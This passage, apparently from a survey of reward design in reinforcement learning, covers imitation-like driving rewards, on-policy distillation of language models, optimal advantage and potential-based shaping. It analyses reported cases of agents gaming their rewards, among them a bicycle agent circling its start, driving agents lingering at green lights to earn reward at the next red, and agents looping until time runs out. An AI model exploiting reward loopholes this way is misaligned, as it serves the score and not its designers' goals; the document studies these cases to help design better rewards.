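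The terminal penalty also contributed to the score, which fell from 86.51 to 79.14 when collisions no longer ended the episode. Canevaro and colleagues present the rules for ending an episode as limits on where a recording can still serve as a reference, not as preferences about driving, but a penalty for collisions is also an outcome reward.

The reward in *CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is closer still to regression. The planner outputs a series of future positions, and its action at each step is the next position. The main reward is minus the distance between that position and where the human driver went. A separate controller works out the steering afterwards, so the agent doesn't have to learn how to get there. It can reach a distance of zero at every step by outputting the right position. The discount rate is 0.1, so each reward counts for a tenth as much as the one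 before it. During training, the network also receives the human's route and approximate average speed as inputs.

Further terms subtract 1 for a planned position that collides with something or lies off the road. Their contribution shows up in nuPlan scores for scenes with replayed traffic, where all the planners below share the same basic design:

| Training signal | nuPlan score |
|---|---|
| Collision and off-road penalties only | 31.79 |
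| Distance to the expert only | 90.44 |
| Distance and penalties | 94.07 |
| Ordinary imitation, same design options | 91.51 |
| Ordinary imitation, best design options | 93.41 |

With the penalties alone, the planner mostly stood still, since moving could only lose it points. With the distance reward alone, it did about as well as ordinary imitation with the same options, though slightly worse. The derivation predicts this similarity for an agent that picks its target directly and hardly looks ahead. The planner beat imitation only when the penalties were added to the distance reward, and only slightly. Zhang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on an expert may keep the planner from finding solutions better than a human's.

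### A racing line to follow, then to beat

In racing, a calculation can supply the target behaviour instead of a human driver. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, first compute the path around the track with the least total bending, then the fastest speed that the car's grip and engine allow at each point on it. The agent receives reward for staying near that path, matching the speed and pointing in the right direction. The position term is 1/(1 + l²), where l is the distance from the path in metres, so a car one metre away gets half the maximum.

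With the published weights, the three terms that reward agreement with the calculation supply up to 1.5 of the 2.3 points available at each step, or about two-thirds. The rest is for staying on the track and going fast, and there is a small bonus for finishing a lap.

Leng and colleagues use the computed speed as the target for the first 200,000 of 250,000 training steps. They then replace it with the car's maximum speed everywhere, because the computed speeds are cautious and they want the agent to beat them. The formula for the speed term stays the same, but its target no longer depends on the bend ahead. A target guides the agent's decisions only if it varies with the situation, so the agent now has to find out for itself where to brake. The agent that Toromanoff and colleagues trained had this problem throughout training, because its desired speed was fixed.

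The racing agent lapped its training track in 53.94 seconds, compared with 64.24 for a conventional controller. Switching targets after 100,000, 150,000 or 220,000 steps gave slower laps. An agent without any of the guidance took 115.28 seconds. The guidance also included the racing line as an input to the agent, so it is unknown how much of that difference is due to the reward.

### A teacher that scores every token

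Language models write text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. In on-policy distillation, a smaller student model writes an answer and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores every token of it. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits the approach to work from 2024 and to a 2025 publication by Lu and Thinking Machines Lab, which several later papers follow. The reward for a token, as *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives it, compares the probabilities that the two models assigned to it:

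r = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

The reward for a token is positive if the teacher was more likely than the student to write it at that point, and negative if less likely. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, the student might give each a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The reward is then log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for the first token and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for the second, so the student's average reward is −0.51. This average is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the teacher, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average reaches its maximum of 0 only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

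The same objective can give the student either a score or a full answer. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) lists three versions, which compare the student's probabilities with the teacher's for the whole vocabulary, for the few tokens the student rates most likely, or only for the token it wrote. Comparing the whole vocabulary shows the student what the teacher would have done, as in supervised learning, while the single-token version only scores what the student did. The single-token version takes the least compute and is the most widely used. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) notes that its score equals the full comparison on average, so the student loses only precision in each update, as the agent guessing speeds did.

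Practitioners also often use only the immediate reward for each token. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the exact gradient, in which each token should get credit for the rewards of all the tokens after it, but that sum is noisy and depends on the length of the answer. If the student can match a single teacher exactly, ignoring later rewards does not make the final result worse, because the best average reward from any point onwards is 0. However, *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that when several teachers are blended, the best next token also depends on how well the teachers' preferences agree over the possible continuations. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that avoids blending by sending each question to one teacher, chosen by subject.

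The main part of reinforcement learning that remains is the choice of situations to train on. The student's own writing determines where the teacher's judgement applies, as *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts it, and the teacher supplies the target there. The method has also returned to driving, where *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) uses the same token reward as a baseline for training a language model to plan a vehicle's movements.

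### A reward that contains the whole solution

A designer who had completely solved a task could write a reward that leaves the agent nothing to plan. The optimal advantage of an action is the return the agent can still expect after taking it, minus the return it could expect by acting perfectly:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

V* is the best expected return from state s, and Q* is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage, Q* − V*, is 0 for the best action in every state and negative for any worse action.

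On the row of cells with a reward of −1 per step, V* is minus the number of cells to the goal. A step towards the goal has an optimal advantage of 0, a bump against the wall −1 and a step back −2. The error penalty subtracted 1 for either mistake, so it ranked a trip with two steps back above a faster trip with three bumps. With optimal advantages, the two steps back total −4 and the three bumps −3, which ranks the faster trip higher. But specifying these advantages requires knowing the distance to the goal from every cell.

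*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of the argument about copying. If the highest reward available in every state is 0, the best policies are exactly those that always take an action with the highest immediate reward. The best total reward from any state is then also 0, so the best action doesn't depend on later rewards or the discount rate. Using the optimal advantage as the reward therefore keeps the best policies of the original task. It also makes most of reinforcement learning unnecessary, because an agent with access to the reward function could just pick the action with the highest reward.

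Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are interested in this because of rewards learned from human judgements. In the usual method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and a model learns a reward that explains their choices. Its designers assume that people prefer the clip with more total reward, but Knox and colleagues think that people judge how good the decisions were. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step, two clips of two steps each have the same total reward of −2, even if one agent walks towards the goal and the other walks away. Most people would prefer the first clip. If people do choose this way, the model has learned an approximation of the optimal advantage, and the designers have mistaken it for a reward.

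The mistake does surprisingly little harm, and in their small grid tasks agents learned faster with this function than with the true reward. Problems come from errors in the approximation. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which of two equally long clips is preferred, so the comparisons don't fix the overall level of reward. If some loop of moves has a positive total, the agent can repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent does better by finishing, even in a task where it should keep going. In 1,080 runs, they compared agents that maximised the learned function over time with agents that just took the action it scored highest. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. When they shifted the learned rewards so that the best action in every state scored exactly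 0, the differences disappeared.

They apply the same reading to language models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. Developers trained these models on human comparisons and treated each reply as a separate task, which amounts to setting γ to 0 in a conversation. This choice is hard to justify if the learned function is a reward, but harmless if it is the optimal advantage. The reading depends on people judging decisions, which earlier experiments on human preferences supported in a much simpler setting.

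### Which behaviour a reward can single out

Labels can specify behaviour that no ordinary reward can. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied when a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, can pick out a designer's chosen set of acceptable policies. They proved that Markov rewards can express many such sets but not all, and gave efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

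*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a counterexample with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies are the two that act differently in the two states. Similarly, a traffic law might allow everyone to drive on the left or everyone to drive on the right, as long as the side is the same on every street. But a reward that makes both left and right optimal on each street also makes switching sides between streets optimal. Another counterexample involves a state that the agent never reaches. Someone may care what a policy would do there, but no reward the agent receives can depend on it.

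*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers policies that must be optimal from every state. It shows that a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if it consists of all policies that choose from a list of allowed actions in each state. Given such a list, the proof constructs the reward as an error penalty, with 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other. Conversely, every reward determines such a list, made up of the actions with the highest Q* in each state.

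The condition also rules out deliberate randomness. No Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if all three moves are optimal, always playing rock is too. On-policy distillation can teach a student to randomise because its reward, unlike a Markov reward, depends on the student's own probabilities as well as on the token. Using a reward with several separate components is another way around the limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that such rewards can single out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

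### What fixes the degree

Every reward determines a list of best actions, but rewards differ in how much of the work of finding that list the designer has already done. The −1 per step on the row of cells makes "east" the best action, but the agent has to discover this, whereas the error penalty specifies "east" directly. Most driving rewards fall between these two, and where they fall depends on a few features of the training set-up.

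| Training method | Source of the target | What the agent chooses | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Teacher model | The next token | 0 in common practice |
| CarPlanner | Human recording | The next position | 0.1 |
| DriveMLP | Human recording | Steering and acceleration | 0.7 |
| Leng and colleagues | Computed racing line | Steering and acceleration | 0.99 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | Hand-written rules | Steering and pedals | 0.99 |

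The discount rates apply per decision, and the agents make decisions at different intervals. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent acts ten times a second, so 0.99 per decision is about 0.90 per second, compared with 0.7 for DriveMLP. The table also leaves out the quality of the target. Even with the same formula and discount rate, a target speed computed for the next bend gives the agent more of the solution than a constant target speed does.

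One way to combine these features is to ask how well an agent would do if it maximized only its next reward. If the reward were the optimal advantage, the agent would act optimally. If the reward were for matching a fixed desired speed, it would drive through red lights. If the desired speed fell as the car approached a red light, the agent would brake, because the reward would already account for the light ahead.

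By this measure, the same reward can be close to a label in some situations and far from one in others. Toromanoff and colleagues' rule covers red lights and obstacles in the car's way, so the agent needs little foresight there. For dangers the rule doesn't cover, the agent can learn only from the collision penalty and the loss of future reward, and must work out by trial and error what it should have done.

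## When does extra guidance leave the task unchanged?

A designer can add guidance without changing the task by scoring every state and rewarding only changes in the score, so the agent gains when the score rises and loses when it falls. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that guidance of this form, called potential-based shaping, never changes which policies are best. A reward for progress along a route has this form except where a drive ends early, but a reward for holding a target speed does not. The proof does not cover how quickly or safely an agent learns. Some researchers argue that an agent with limited abilities should train on a different reward from the one its designer cares about.

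### Taking the bonus back

The direction bonus on the row of cells failed because the agent gained a point for each step towards the goal and lost nothing for stepping back. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

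In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. With a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, the agent gains 2 points by moving forward and loses only 1 by moving back. It therefore gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and does best by never reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move in the wrong direction fixes this, because the agent then loses 2 points by going forward and back, as it did without the bonus.

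Ng and colleagues' method generalises this repair. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the true reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount rate γ has to be the one the agent uses for its return. Over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, … s_T, the discounted guidance adds up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

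The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. Every potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, the guidance adds up to −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so this adds the same amount to every policy's return. The ranking of policies, including which one is best, therefore stays the same. In a task without an end, γᵀ shrinks towards 0 and the result is the same.

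For example, an agent starts two cells from a goal, gets +1 for arriving and has a discount rate of 0.9. The potential is minus the number of cells to the goal.

| What the agent does | True return | Guidance, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Takes one step back first | 0.729 | 2 | 2.729 |
| Paces between the two nearest cells for ever | 0 | 2 | 2 |

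The individual steps still give plenty of feedback. The first step towards the goal earns 1.1, while a first step back loses 0.7. Pacing back and forth earns 1.1 for each step forward and loses only 0.8 for each step back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore corrects the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. The steps of a loop can earn it, but the discounted total of shaping reward over the whole run is the same for every policy.

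A potential can also be wrong without misleading a perfect learner. Suppose again that the goal moves to the west end of the row of eleven cells while the designer's potential still measures the distance to the east end. With the time penalty as the true reward and no discounting, walking west gives a return of −5, and pushing against the east wall for 100 steps gives −100. The outdated guidance adds 5 to both returns, so walking west remains far better. Under the error penalty, pushing against the wall was the best policy given the same outdated belief.

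Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of guidance is safe in every task. Another form can be safe in a particular task, but the designer has to know the task well enough to check. For instance, adding the direction bonus of 1 to the time penalty gives exactly the error penalty, and walking straight to the goal stays optimal. If the bonus is above 2, shuttling back and forth earns a net positive reward.

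### Where the episode ends

The condition on final states is easy to overlook. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition removes the potential added by the one before. Nothing follows the last transition, so a final state with a potential above 0 gives the agent a bonus for ending there. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) restores the guarantee by setting the potential to 0 at the last step of an episode, whatever it was before.

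If every final state has a potential of 0, a car that crashes loses the reward it earned for progress. Suppose the route is 770 metres long, there is no discounting, and the potential equals the metres covered so far. A car that crashes after 300 metres has earned 300 points and loses them all in the crash. A car that arrives earns 770 points and loses them on arrival. The guidance adds nothing to the total reward for either drive, so the designer needs a separate true reward to make arriving worthwhile.

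The 2017 CARLA reward lets a car keep its points for progress after a crash. A car that crashes after 300 metres keeps about 300 points, while a parked car has none. This partial credit changes the task because it assigns a value to an unfinished trip. Someone who thinks crashing is worse than staying parked would have to subtract more than 300 points for this crash, and more still for a crash near the destination.

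*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks where only reaching the goal earns a true reward. If every final potential is 0, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. Its method therefore keeps the potential of the last state, so that these episodes can earn partial credit. This gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the task unchanged in order to speed up learning more.

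### Progress and target speed

Without discounting, a reward for progress is a difference of potentials, where the potential is minus the remaining distance. The rewards at each step add up to the distance covered towards the goal over the whole drive. Driving around the block earns nothing overall, because the car loses as much while moving away as it gains on the way back. With a discount rate of 0.99, the plain difference is no longer exactly potential-based. It equals potential-based guidance minus 1% of the remaining distance at every step, which favours early progress.

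A target-speed reward fails the same test. Suppose a car circles a block once a minute at the desired 40 km/h. Each lap ends at the same place and speed, so any potential returns to its starting value and undiscounted guidance based on it must add up to 0. Toromanoff and colleagues' speed term instead gives the car 600 points per lap.

With discounting, a potential can produce a constant reward in a drive that never ends. For example, with γ = 0.99, a potential of −100 in every state gives exactly +1 per step. But potential-based guidance gives the same total to every endless drive from the same starting point. No potential can reproduce the speed term, because that term gives a total of 100 to a car that circles at 40 km/h and 90 to one that circles at 36 km/h.

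A reward can depend on changes in speed or on speed itself. The 2017 CARLA reward counts only changes, so slowing down cancels what the car earned by speeding up. Another reward on Knox's list gives (v − 40)/40 at each step for speeds v between 40 and 80 km/h, so the car keeps earning it for as long as it drives fast. A designer could also rewrite a target speed as a potential, such as −|v − v_desired|/40. Accelerating from rest to 40 km/h on an open road would then earn 1 point in total, and holding that speed would earn nothing more. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, studies this kind of conversion for a walking robot.

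A reward is supervisory if the agent can collect it by matching the designer's idea of good driving without getting anything done. This doesn't depend on how often the reward gives feedback, since progress and target speed both give it at every step.

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) separated the effect of how often rewards are given from the effect of what they are given for. They used a game where the agent must discover and remember an invisible path. One type of network succeeded in 16% of games when only success earned a reward. Frequent rewards for advancing along the path raised this to 75%, while equally frequent rewards for re-entering familiar squares lowered it to 7%. The rewards for familiar squares were also much smaller, so the comparison isn't perfectly even, but they lowered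 the success rate despite their size.

Few designers of driving rewards use potentials. Eight of the published driving rewards that Knox and his co-authors examined most closely included shaping. Only two of the eight papers acknowledged this, and none explicitly separated the guidance from the true reward, used a recognised safe method or discussed whether the guidance was safe.

### Guidance as a starting estimate

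Sutton and Barto advised putting knowledge about good behaviour into the initial value estimates instead of the reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect. His proof covers Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state, and he extends it to related algorithms.

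He compares two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but its table starts with each state's potential added to every entry for that state. In the example with a discount rate of 0.9, suppose both learners step from two cells away to one cell away, and move their estimates halfway towards each new observation.

- The shaped learner starts at 0, observes a reward of 1.1 and raises its estimate to 0.55.
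- The other learner starts at −2. It gets no reward and lands in a cell that it values at −1, so it observes 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. It raises its estimate from −2 to −1.45.

Both estimates rise by 0.55, and Wiewiora proves that their changes always stay equal. The two tables always differ by the state's potential, which is the same for every action in that state. Nearly all common methods of choosing an action depend only on the differences between a state's entries, so with these methods the two learners also behave identically.

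A mistaken potential does no lasting harm, because experience can overwrite it like any other starting estimate. For small tasks, Wiewiora recommends entering the starting estimates directly in the table and leaving the reward unchanged.

### How much experience a potential can save

Shaping speeds up learning mainly by giving the agent information about the goal while it is still far away. Suppose a Q-learner on the row of cells starts with a table of zeros, gets +1 at the goal and happens to walk straight there each time. On the first walk, only the estimate for the last step changes. The second walk changes the estimate for the step before it, because that step now leads to a cell with a positive value. The agent needs five walks to learn anything about its first step. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the first walk already raises the estimate for "east" in all five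 cells.

The best possible potential is V*, the best expected return from each state. On the row with the time penalty, the true reward plus this guidance equals the optimal advantage of each move, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. A perfect potential therefore makes the original task very close to supervised learning.

Designers rarely know V*, but Ng and colleagues tried to approximate it. In one of their grid worlds, a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They estimated that an agent makes about 0.8 cells of progress per move, so they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as a potential. An error in this estimate can slow learning, but it can't change the best policy.

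Wiewiora cites earlier theory on tasks where the agent must find a goal as fast as possible. If the starting estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Suppose that in each cell of a corridor, one move leads onwards and the other leads back to the start. An agent that chooses at random needs 2,046 moves on average to get through ten cells, and about 2.1 million to get through twenty.

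A potential acts as a set of starting estimates, so a pessimistic one can make an easy search very long. Estimates that are too high avoid this problem, because each disappointing attempt lowers the estimate for the move just made and pushes the agent towards moves it hasn't tried. If actions have predictable results, the time to find the goal then grows only polynomially.

### Guidance that fades

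People often want to give advice about actions, such as "turn left here", which a potential over states can't express directly. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes an extension in which the potential also depends on the action. The agent must then add the potential back to its value estimates when it chooses an action, because shaping no longer shifts every action's estimate by the same amount.

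*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any reward into potential form. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the guidance to zero during training, so that the agent finishes with only the true reward. This approach works with any kind of advice, including a target speed.

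Withdrawing guidance makes the final reward correct, but the agent still has to recover from what it learned before. For example, once the misleading reward is gone, the agent that learned to push against the east wall after the goal had moved west loses 1 point per step, whichever way it goes. It discovers that west is better only if it still tries other moves often enough to reach the west end. The racing agent of Leng and colleagues had an easier transition because it already drove around the track when its designers replaced the computed speeds with a faster target.

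### What the proof leaves out

The proof compares whole episodes, but a learning algorithm changes its policy long before it has compared them all. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured the difference with PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains neural networks. Their agent had to find the single opening in a wall, or in a strip of deadly lava, on a nine-by-nine grid. It saw only the area around itself, seven or five cells across.

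Experiments confirmed that the form of the guidance matters. None of 20 agents learned the task when they received a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no deduction for moving away. When the same distances were given in potential form, agents with the wider view reached the goal in 97% of final tests with the wall and 61% with the lava.

Even with the correct form, more agents died early in training. The potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start, and lava counted as a final state with a potential of 0. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava therefore earned about 0.5 immediately, while the best step towards the goal earned 0.12. The guidance adds up to the same amount over a whole episode either way, so a perfect learner has no reason to prefer the lava, but an agent early in training learns mostly from the large immediate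 reward.

During the first 500,000 steps, 53% of training episodes with the wider view ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. Straight-line guidance also draws the agent towards the lava, which may explain some of the extra deaths. With a potential based on the shortest open path, 29% of episodes ended in lava.

Three of ten agents guided by the shortest path also got stuck in the version with an ordinary wall and the narrower view. They never learned to reach the goal and went in loops until time ran out, collecting more reward, before discounting, than they would have earned by arriving. This looked like an effect of the small reward for standing still that appears when a potential is negative and γ is below 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then raised the potential by a constant, which turned that reward into a penalty. Two of ten agents still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

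Malegaonkar and colleagues found a similar gap without any potentials. In the game with the invisible path, they subtracted less than 0.01 from the reward for each step off the path. A perfect player never leaves the path, so the penalty didn't change the best policy. But an agent can only discover the path by making mistakes, and all six types of network they tested ended with a success rate of zero.

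### When a different reward works better

Keeping the best policy unchanged is less valuable if the agent will never find it. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separates the measure of success from the reward the agent learns from. It defines the optimal reward as the one that leads a given agent to the most success, on average, across the environments it may face. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues) calls the search for this reward the optimal reward problem.

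Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated animal in a grid of four connected rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. They measured success by the number of steps the animal spent without hunger. Thirst didn't count, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 rewards based on hunger and thirst, letting the animal learn for 75,000 steps each time. The best reward penalised hunger by 0.01 per step, and by 0.05 if the animal was thirsty as well. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalised thirst.

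The penalty had to be about the right size, and some rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the animal neglected food. The search covered only rewards for being hungry or thirsty, so it didn't test whether a potential that rewarded the change from thirsty to not thirsty would have worked as well.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, link the benefit of extra rewards to limits on the agent's planning. Their simulated bird looks for worms in three corridors and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. They rewarded it for eating and added a bonus for actions it hadn't taken recently in the same place, which made it search more systematically. For some planning depths, the bonus helped as much as planning two steps further ahead. But a bird that planned at least eight steps ahead could always foresee its next meal, and no other reward worked better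 than rewarding it only for eating.

In a harder version, the bird couldn't see the worm until it reached it, and it couldn't remember where it had already looked.

| Agent | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | about 116,000 |
| Moving at random | 167 |
| Best reward found, mostly for novelty | 13 |
| Able to remember where it had looked | 9 |

Sorg and colleagues conclude that designers should often give limited agents a reward different from their own goal. They also conjecture that the advantage of doing so disappears as the agents' limits do. Toromanoff and colleagues' speed rule fits this account, since it made braking worthwhile for an agent that had failed to learn the delayed benefit of stopping. An agent with more training or better foresight might not need the rule, but it would still be trained to follow the rule even where the rule is wrong.

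These experiments support searching for useful rewards more than relying on a designer's intuition. Both groups chose their rewards by measuring how much the resulting agents ate, which requires a clear definition of success and many training runs. A designer who sets a target speed and sees the agent learn faster has not compared rewards in this way. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, without the designer noticing.

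## What happens when the designer's targets are wrong?

An agent trained with a target-behaviour reward earns full reward for following the designer's rule, even where another behaviour would work better. This can limit how well the agent performs. It can also create loopholes that let the agent earn reward for behaviour nobody wanted. Designers usually catch the worst loopholes by watching trained agents and adjusting the reward, but the adjusted reward may work well only with the algorithm and settings they used to train those agents.

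### Keeping to the middle of the track

Racing drivers enter a bend wide, cut across to the inside edge and exit wide, which makes the curve gentler. On a right-angle bend with a centre-line radius of 20 metres and 2 metres of usable road on either side of that line, the gentlest arc that fits has a radius of about 32 metres. Cornering speed grows with the square root of the radius, so a car on that arc can go about 26% faster than one following the centre line.

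Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a rally video game, and it did not learn to take bends this way. Its reward at each step was

r = v(cos α − d)

where v is the speed, α is the angle between the car and the road, and d is the distance from the middle of the road. A car pointing straight along the road at d = 0.2 has to drive 25% faster to earn what it would earn in the middle. If d is in metres, being 20 centimetres off centre therefore uses up nearly all the gain from the racing line in the example.

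Jaritz and colleagues attribute the poor racing lines to the network's lack of anticipation and to the car always trying to stay in the centre of the track. They didn't test how much each contributed. Among the eight shaped driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, theirs was the only one whose designers mentioned an undesirable effect of the shaping.

The designers had a good reason for the distance term. They considered a racing score far too sparse for learning because it arrives only at the end of the track. An earlier reward used only speed and angle, and it didn't stop cars from sliding along the guard rail, because the rail runs parallel to the road. In a comparison on one track, adding the distance penalty reduced collisions from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre and average speed from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h.

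Jaritz and colleagues also tried penalising distance only after the car had left its lane, which would have let the agent choose its own line. This reduced collisions too, but it worked less well than the two rewards that penalised distance more smoothly. They suspect that the learning algorithm got too little guidance because the penalty didn't change while the car was in its lane. The centre-line target may have made the agent a worse racer, but it also helped the agent learn to drive.

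### When changing lanes costs as much as crashing

A target of this kind can discourage a driver from avoiding danger on a public road. Knox and colleagues give the example of the lane-change penalty in *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues, 2019). The agent in that paper earns 1 per step at its desired speed, earns less the further it is from that speed, and loses 0.01 whenever it chooses to change lanes.

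The 0.01 penalty for changing lanes is too small to prevent overtaking. A car stuck at 80 km/h with a desired speed of 100 loses 0.2 at every step, so overtaking quickly makes up for the penalty. But moving away from an erratic driver brings no extra speed, so the agent only incurs the penalty. The reward has no collision term because a separate safety module handles collision avoidance. This limits the harm, but the module responds to an unsafe lane change by keeping the car in its lane, which doesn't help if the danger is in that lane.

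*Benchmarking Lane-changing Decision-making for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a much harsher penalty. The agent earns 0.2 per decision at its desired speed and loses 1 for a collision. It also loses 1 for a lane change and gets no speed reward for that decision.

Suppose a car at its desired speed will crash with probability q if it stays in its lane, while changing lanes is safe. Suppose also that a crash ends the drive, and that the car can otherwise expect a further reward of F. Ignoring discounting, the expected returns are:

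- Staying: 0.2 − q + (1 − q)F
- Changing lanes: −1 + F

Changing lanes is better only if q, the crash risk of staying in the lane, is greater than 1.2/(1 + F), where F is the reward from later decisions. With ten more decisions at the desired speed, F is 2, so the best policy stays in its lane unless the crash risk is above 40%. With a hundred more, the limit is about 6%. If a crash doesn't end the drive, the best policy never changes lanes, because even a certain crash gives −0.8 and a safe lane change gives −1.

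Roach's reward leaves the agent no choice of lane. A route-finding algorithm that ignores traffic decides where the car should change lanes, and the drive ends if the car strays too far from the planned path. If another vehicle is in the way, the car has to stop and wait for a gap, even on a highway. Jaeger and colleagues found that the car often crashed instead of stopping. They object that such rewards treat the decisions of a simple planner "as if they were optimal".

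Jaeger and colleagues' agents mostly kept to the planned lane even when the reward allowed them to leave it, because the route was also drawn on the map the agents received as input. The researchers then drew the route only inside junctions and gave the agents a wider view. Collisions with vehicles fell by about a third, but the agents took more wrong turns, and the average share of the route they completed fell from 94% to 63%. Much more training recovered a large part of that loss.

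A reward based on a planner limits the agent to the planner's performance when following the planner earns more reward than doing better. Jaeger and colleagues also state this limit without that condition, which is too strong, since Roach outperformed the Autopilot.

### Waiting at a green light

Roach's desired speed is zero at a red light, so a stationary car there earns the full speed reward. When Jaeger and colleagues trained agents on this reward, some learned to stay stopped after the light turned green. Traffic lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that stays stopped soon earns the full speed reward again.

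If a traffic light is red for 40 seconds and green for 10, one cycle has 500 steps at ten steps per second. A car that stays still for the whole cycle earns 1 on each of the 400 red steps and 0 on each of the 100 green steps, when the desired speed is 6 metres per second. It therefore collects 80% of the maximum speed reward. A car driving steadily at 4.8 metres per second on an open road would earn the same, but it might crash.

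A perfect driver would still set off, because driving at 6 metres per second earns 100%. For a worse driver, the better choice depends on how often it crashes and how soon the light will change. With Roach's discount factor of 0.99, perfect driving is worth 100 points. The table compares setting off with waiting when the driver keeps to the desired speed but sometimes crashes, losing 7 points and ending the drive.

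| Green time left | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if the driver crashes more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 36 points | once every 7 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 60 points | once every 16 seconds |
| 1 second | 89 points | once every 90 seconds |

Roach's training rules end a drive once the car has stood still for 90 seconds. This prevents endless waiting, but a car that arrives as the light turns red can sit through one green phase and still leave before the limit. Ending the wait at 90 seconds lowers the values in the table by less than a point.

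The habit appears early in training, as we would expect from these figures. Jaeger and colleagues show an agent standing at a green light after about 2 million training steps. They report that many training runs eventually escaped it, which supports the designers' view that such problems can be temporary. Under the usual training settings, agents also drove better with Roach's detailed reward than with the simple reward that Jaeger and colleagues propose, but larger training batches reversed the result.

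The habit didn't disappear completely. One fully trained agent approached a green light at 4 metres per second, slowed to 3, and sped up to 5 after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that it slowed down to improve its chances of catching the next red light. They inferred this from its behaviour and did not test it, for example by changing the timing of the lights. The explanation is consistent with the reward, which gives a car 0.67 per step at 4 metres per second and 1 per step at a red light.

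Under the speed rule, the agent scores well for standing still at a red light and badly for standing still at a green one, which is sensible at each moment. The problem is that these scores are added together, so the agent can make up for standing at a green light by standing at the next red.

### Riding in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early case of the same mistake. The goal was a kilometre away, and the agent rode in circles because it got a bonus for moving closer and no penalty for riding away again.

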